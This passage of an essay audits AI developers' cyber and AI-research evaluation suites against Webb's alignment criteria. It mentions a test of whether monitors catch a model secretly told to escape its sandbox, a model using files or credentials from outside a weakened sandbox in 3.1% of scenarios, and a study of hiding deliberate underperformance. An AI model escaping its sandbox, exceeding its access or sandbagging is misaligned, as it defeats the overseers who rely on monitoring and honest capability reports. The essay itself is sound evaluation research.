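The additional tests make a big difference, but OpenAI designed them for other purposes. Sneaky Sandbox Escape checks whether monitors notice a model's misbehaviour. The model gets a harmless coding job with a secret instruction to escape from its sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can access. The coding jobs are only cover, so the ten sandboxes are a better count of distinct tasks than the 40 jobs. The tests with Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, checked OpenAI's safeguards. An auditor who read only the chapter on dangerous capabilities could miss both.

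Rob T. Lee of Dragos also describes an unnamed frontier model attacking a mock power plant after being told almost nothing. It found two zero-day flaws in the plant's engineering software. The attack is probably level 4 work and covers several objectives, but it involved only one network, so it counts as one task.

The honeypot test would match no objective, because it measures whether a model stays within its instructions, not what it can do. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an Anthropic test of the same kind, with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them. Adding these scenarios to a capability suite would greatly lower its domain concurrence, and anyone who read the 3.1% as a measure of skill would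 badly underestimate the model.

Anthropic's cyber tests seem to have the same emphasis as OpenAI's. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic highlights ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym, which all appear to test the ability to find or exploit flaws. Both companies use ExploitGym, so any fault in it would affect both companies' evidence.

Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 already published flaws in a test called CVE Rediscovery. With so many tasks, the margin of error is less than two percentage points, but the tasks all match a single objective. Adding them to the example suite would lower the balance index for "getting in" from 0.76 to 0.35. Some of the flaws may have been in the model's training data, so the test is better evidence of the model's ability to find known flaws than unknown ones.

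### AI research

OpenAI concluded that Astra is below its High level for AI self-improvement, which it defines by a model's effect on OpenAI's researchers. A programming benchmark can measure part of what a model at that level would need to do. OpenAI's Monorepo-Bench, for example, tests whether models can make requested changes to code. OpenAI used 50 Monorepo-Bench tasks to find out whether Astra could hide deliberate underperformance, and gave the model three attempts at each.

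To audit those 50 tasks, suppose that AI research has five objectives: choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running the experiment, and interpreting the results. The tasks easily pass on count, but they all match one objective, writing the code, so range is only 20%. They are probably at level 2 or 3, because someone else has already decided what to change. OpenAI used the tasks here to study sandbagging, so these scores aren't a criticism of its work, but they show what a self-improvement suite made only of programming tasks would lack.

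A suite of long research projects would have the opposite problem. Suppose a developer has four projects that each take a human expert a week and require all five objectives. The table compares this invented suite with the programming tasks and with a combination of the two.

| Measure | 50 programming tasks | 4 research projects | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct tasks | 50 | 4 | 54 |
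| Hits | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Range of knowledge | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Balance index | 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Highest success rate compatible with no task solved | 6% | 53% | No single figure |

The four projects would also satisfy depth, since each is long and connected enough for level 4. They would pass on categorical concurrence if the auditor counts hits and lets each project match all five objectives, although four distinct tasks are fewer than Webb's minimum of six. A model that failed all four could still complete half of similar projects. Adding the programming tasks doesn't help with this, because they provide no evidence about the other four objectives.

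According to Martone and Sireci, Webb considered trade-offs between his criteria realistic. Here the trade-off is mostly about effort, because a project that represents a week of expert work is hard to set up and mark, and the same effort would produce many programming tasks. I would keep the week-long projects and report how few there are.

A doubling of the pace of progress is one way to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and a test suite can't measure it. In its card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports no sustained doubling due to AI and says the model is far from able to replace its researchers. But according to Mowshowitz, METR has since estimated a speed-up inside Anthropic of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. He argues that, given this estimate, Anthropic can't be confident it is below the threshold.

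METR's figure is for a newer internal model, so it doesn't show that Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.2 crossed the line. But Mowshowitz considers the internal model reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in capability. If Anthropic applied the upper-bound rule described earlier, a range that extends to 3 would be enough to count the internal model as having crossed the line.

### What a panel would probably find

These readings suggest six findings, though a panel with access to complete suites could overturn any of them.

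| Expected finding | Main support | Confidence | School tests in 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets and tests on known flaws have more than enough tasks | 490 questions in three biology tests, 1,829 flaws in CVE Rediscovery | High | Similar: count was the strongest criterion |
| There are few distinct tasks of great length | Two expert projects, ten sandboxes | Moderate | No real counterpart |
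| Biology question sets fall short on depth | Formats reach at most level 3, while the project-sized objectives are at level 4 | High for question sets, low once trials are included | Similar |
| Cyber suites do well on depth | Unknown flaws found and exploited in real software | Moderate | Opposite |
| Range is weak for the middle and end of an attack, and for automated production of a weapon | Benchmarks cover mainly discovery and exploitation; four biology tests are all about design | Low to moderate | Similar |
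| Balance is poor over the whole list of objectives | Several cyber tests share one or two objectives | Low | Opposite |

The difference in depth between biology and cyber probably comes from how hard the work is to check. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so a developer can set a model a long, open-ended cyber task and still score it automatically. Checking a biological design or laboratory procedure takes time, materials and trained people. Written questions are much easier to mark, but most are shallower. School tests have the same constraint, which may be why depth was weak there too.

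I have low confidence in the finding about balance because the number of tasks in most of the cyber tests is unknown. The comparison with schools is also less direct than it looks, because Webb's index excludes untested objectives.

Confidence about range is limited because developers may test the later stages privately. They are also more likely to publicise a striking result, such as 81 new browser flaws, than a modest result on persistence. A panel with access to the full suites might find wider coverage than the public documents suggest.

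Developers already fill some of the expected gaps with other evidence. Laboratory studies and expert teams supply the level 4 work that biology questions lack. In cyber, the AI Security Institute's simulated networks test lateral movement and whole attacks, which OpenAI's own benchmarks in the table don't cover. Anthropic had outside testers examine its latest models before release. Frontier Design and METR examined Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), and they and the AI Security Institute examined Mythos 5.2.

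How much an outside test adds depends on what the testers had time to do. The AI Security Institute, for example, had limited time to study whether Astra's reasoning could be monitored. It completed four evaluations, none of which required the model to act over many steps, and made no claim about how well monitoring works overall. An auditor should record such a test only against the objectives it covered, with its own number of tasks and depth level. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic says of AI research that outside findings were "consistent" with its decision, but a statement like this isn't enough for a hit.
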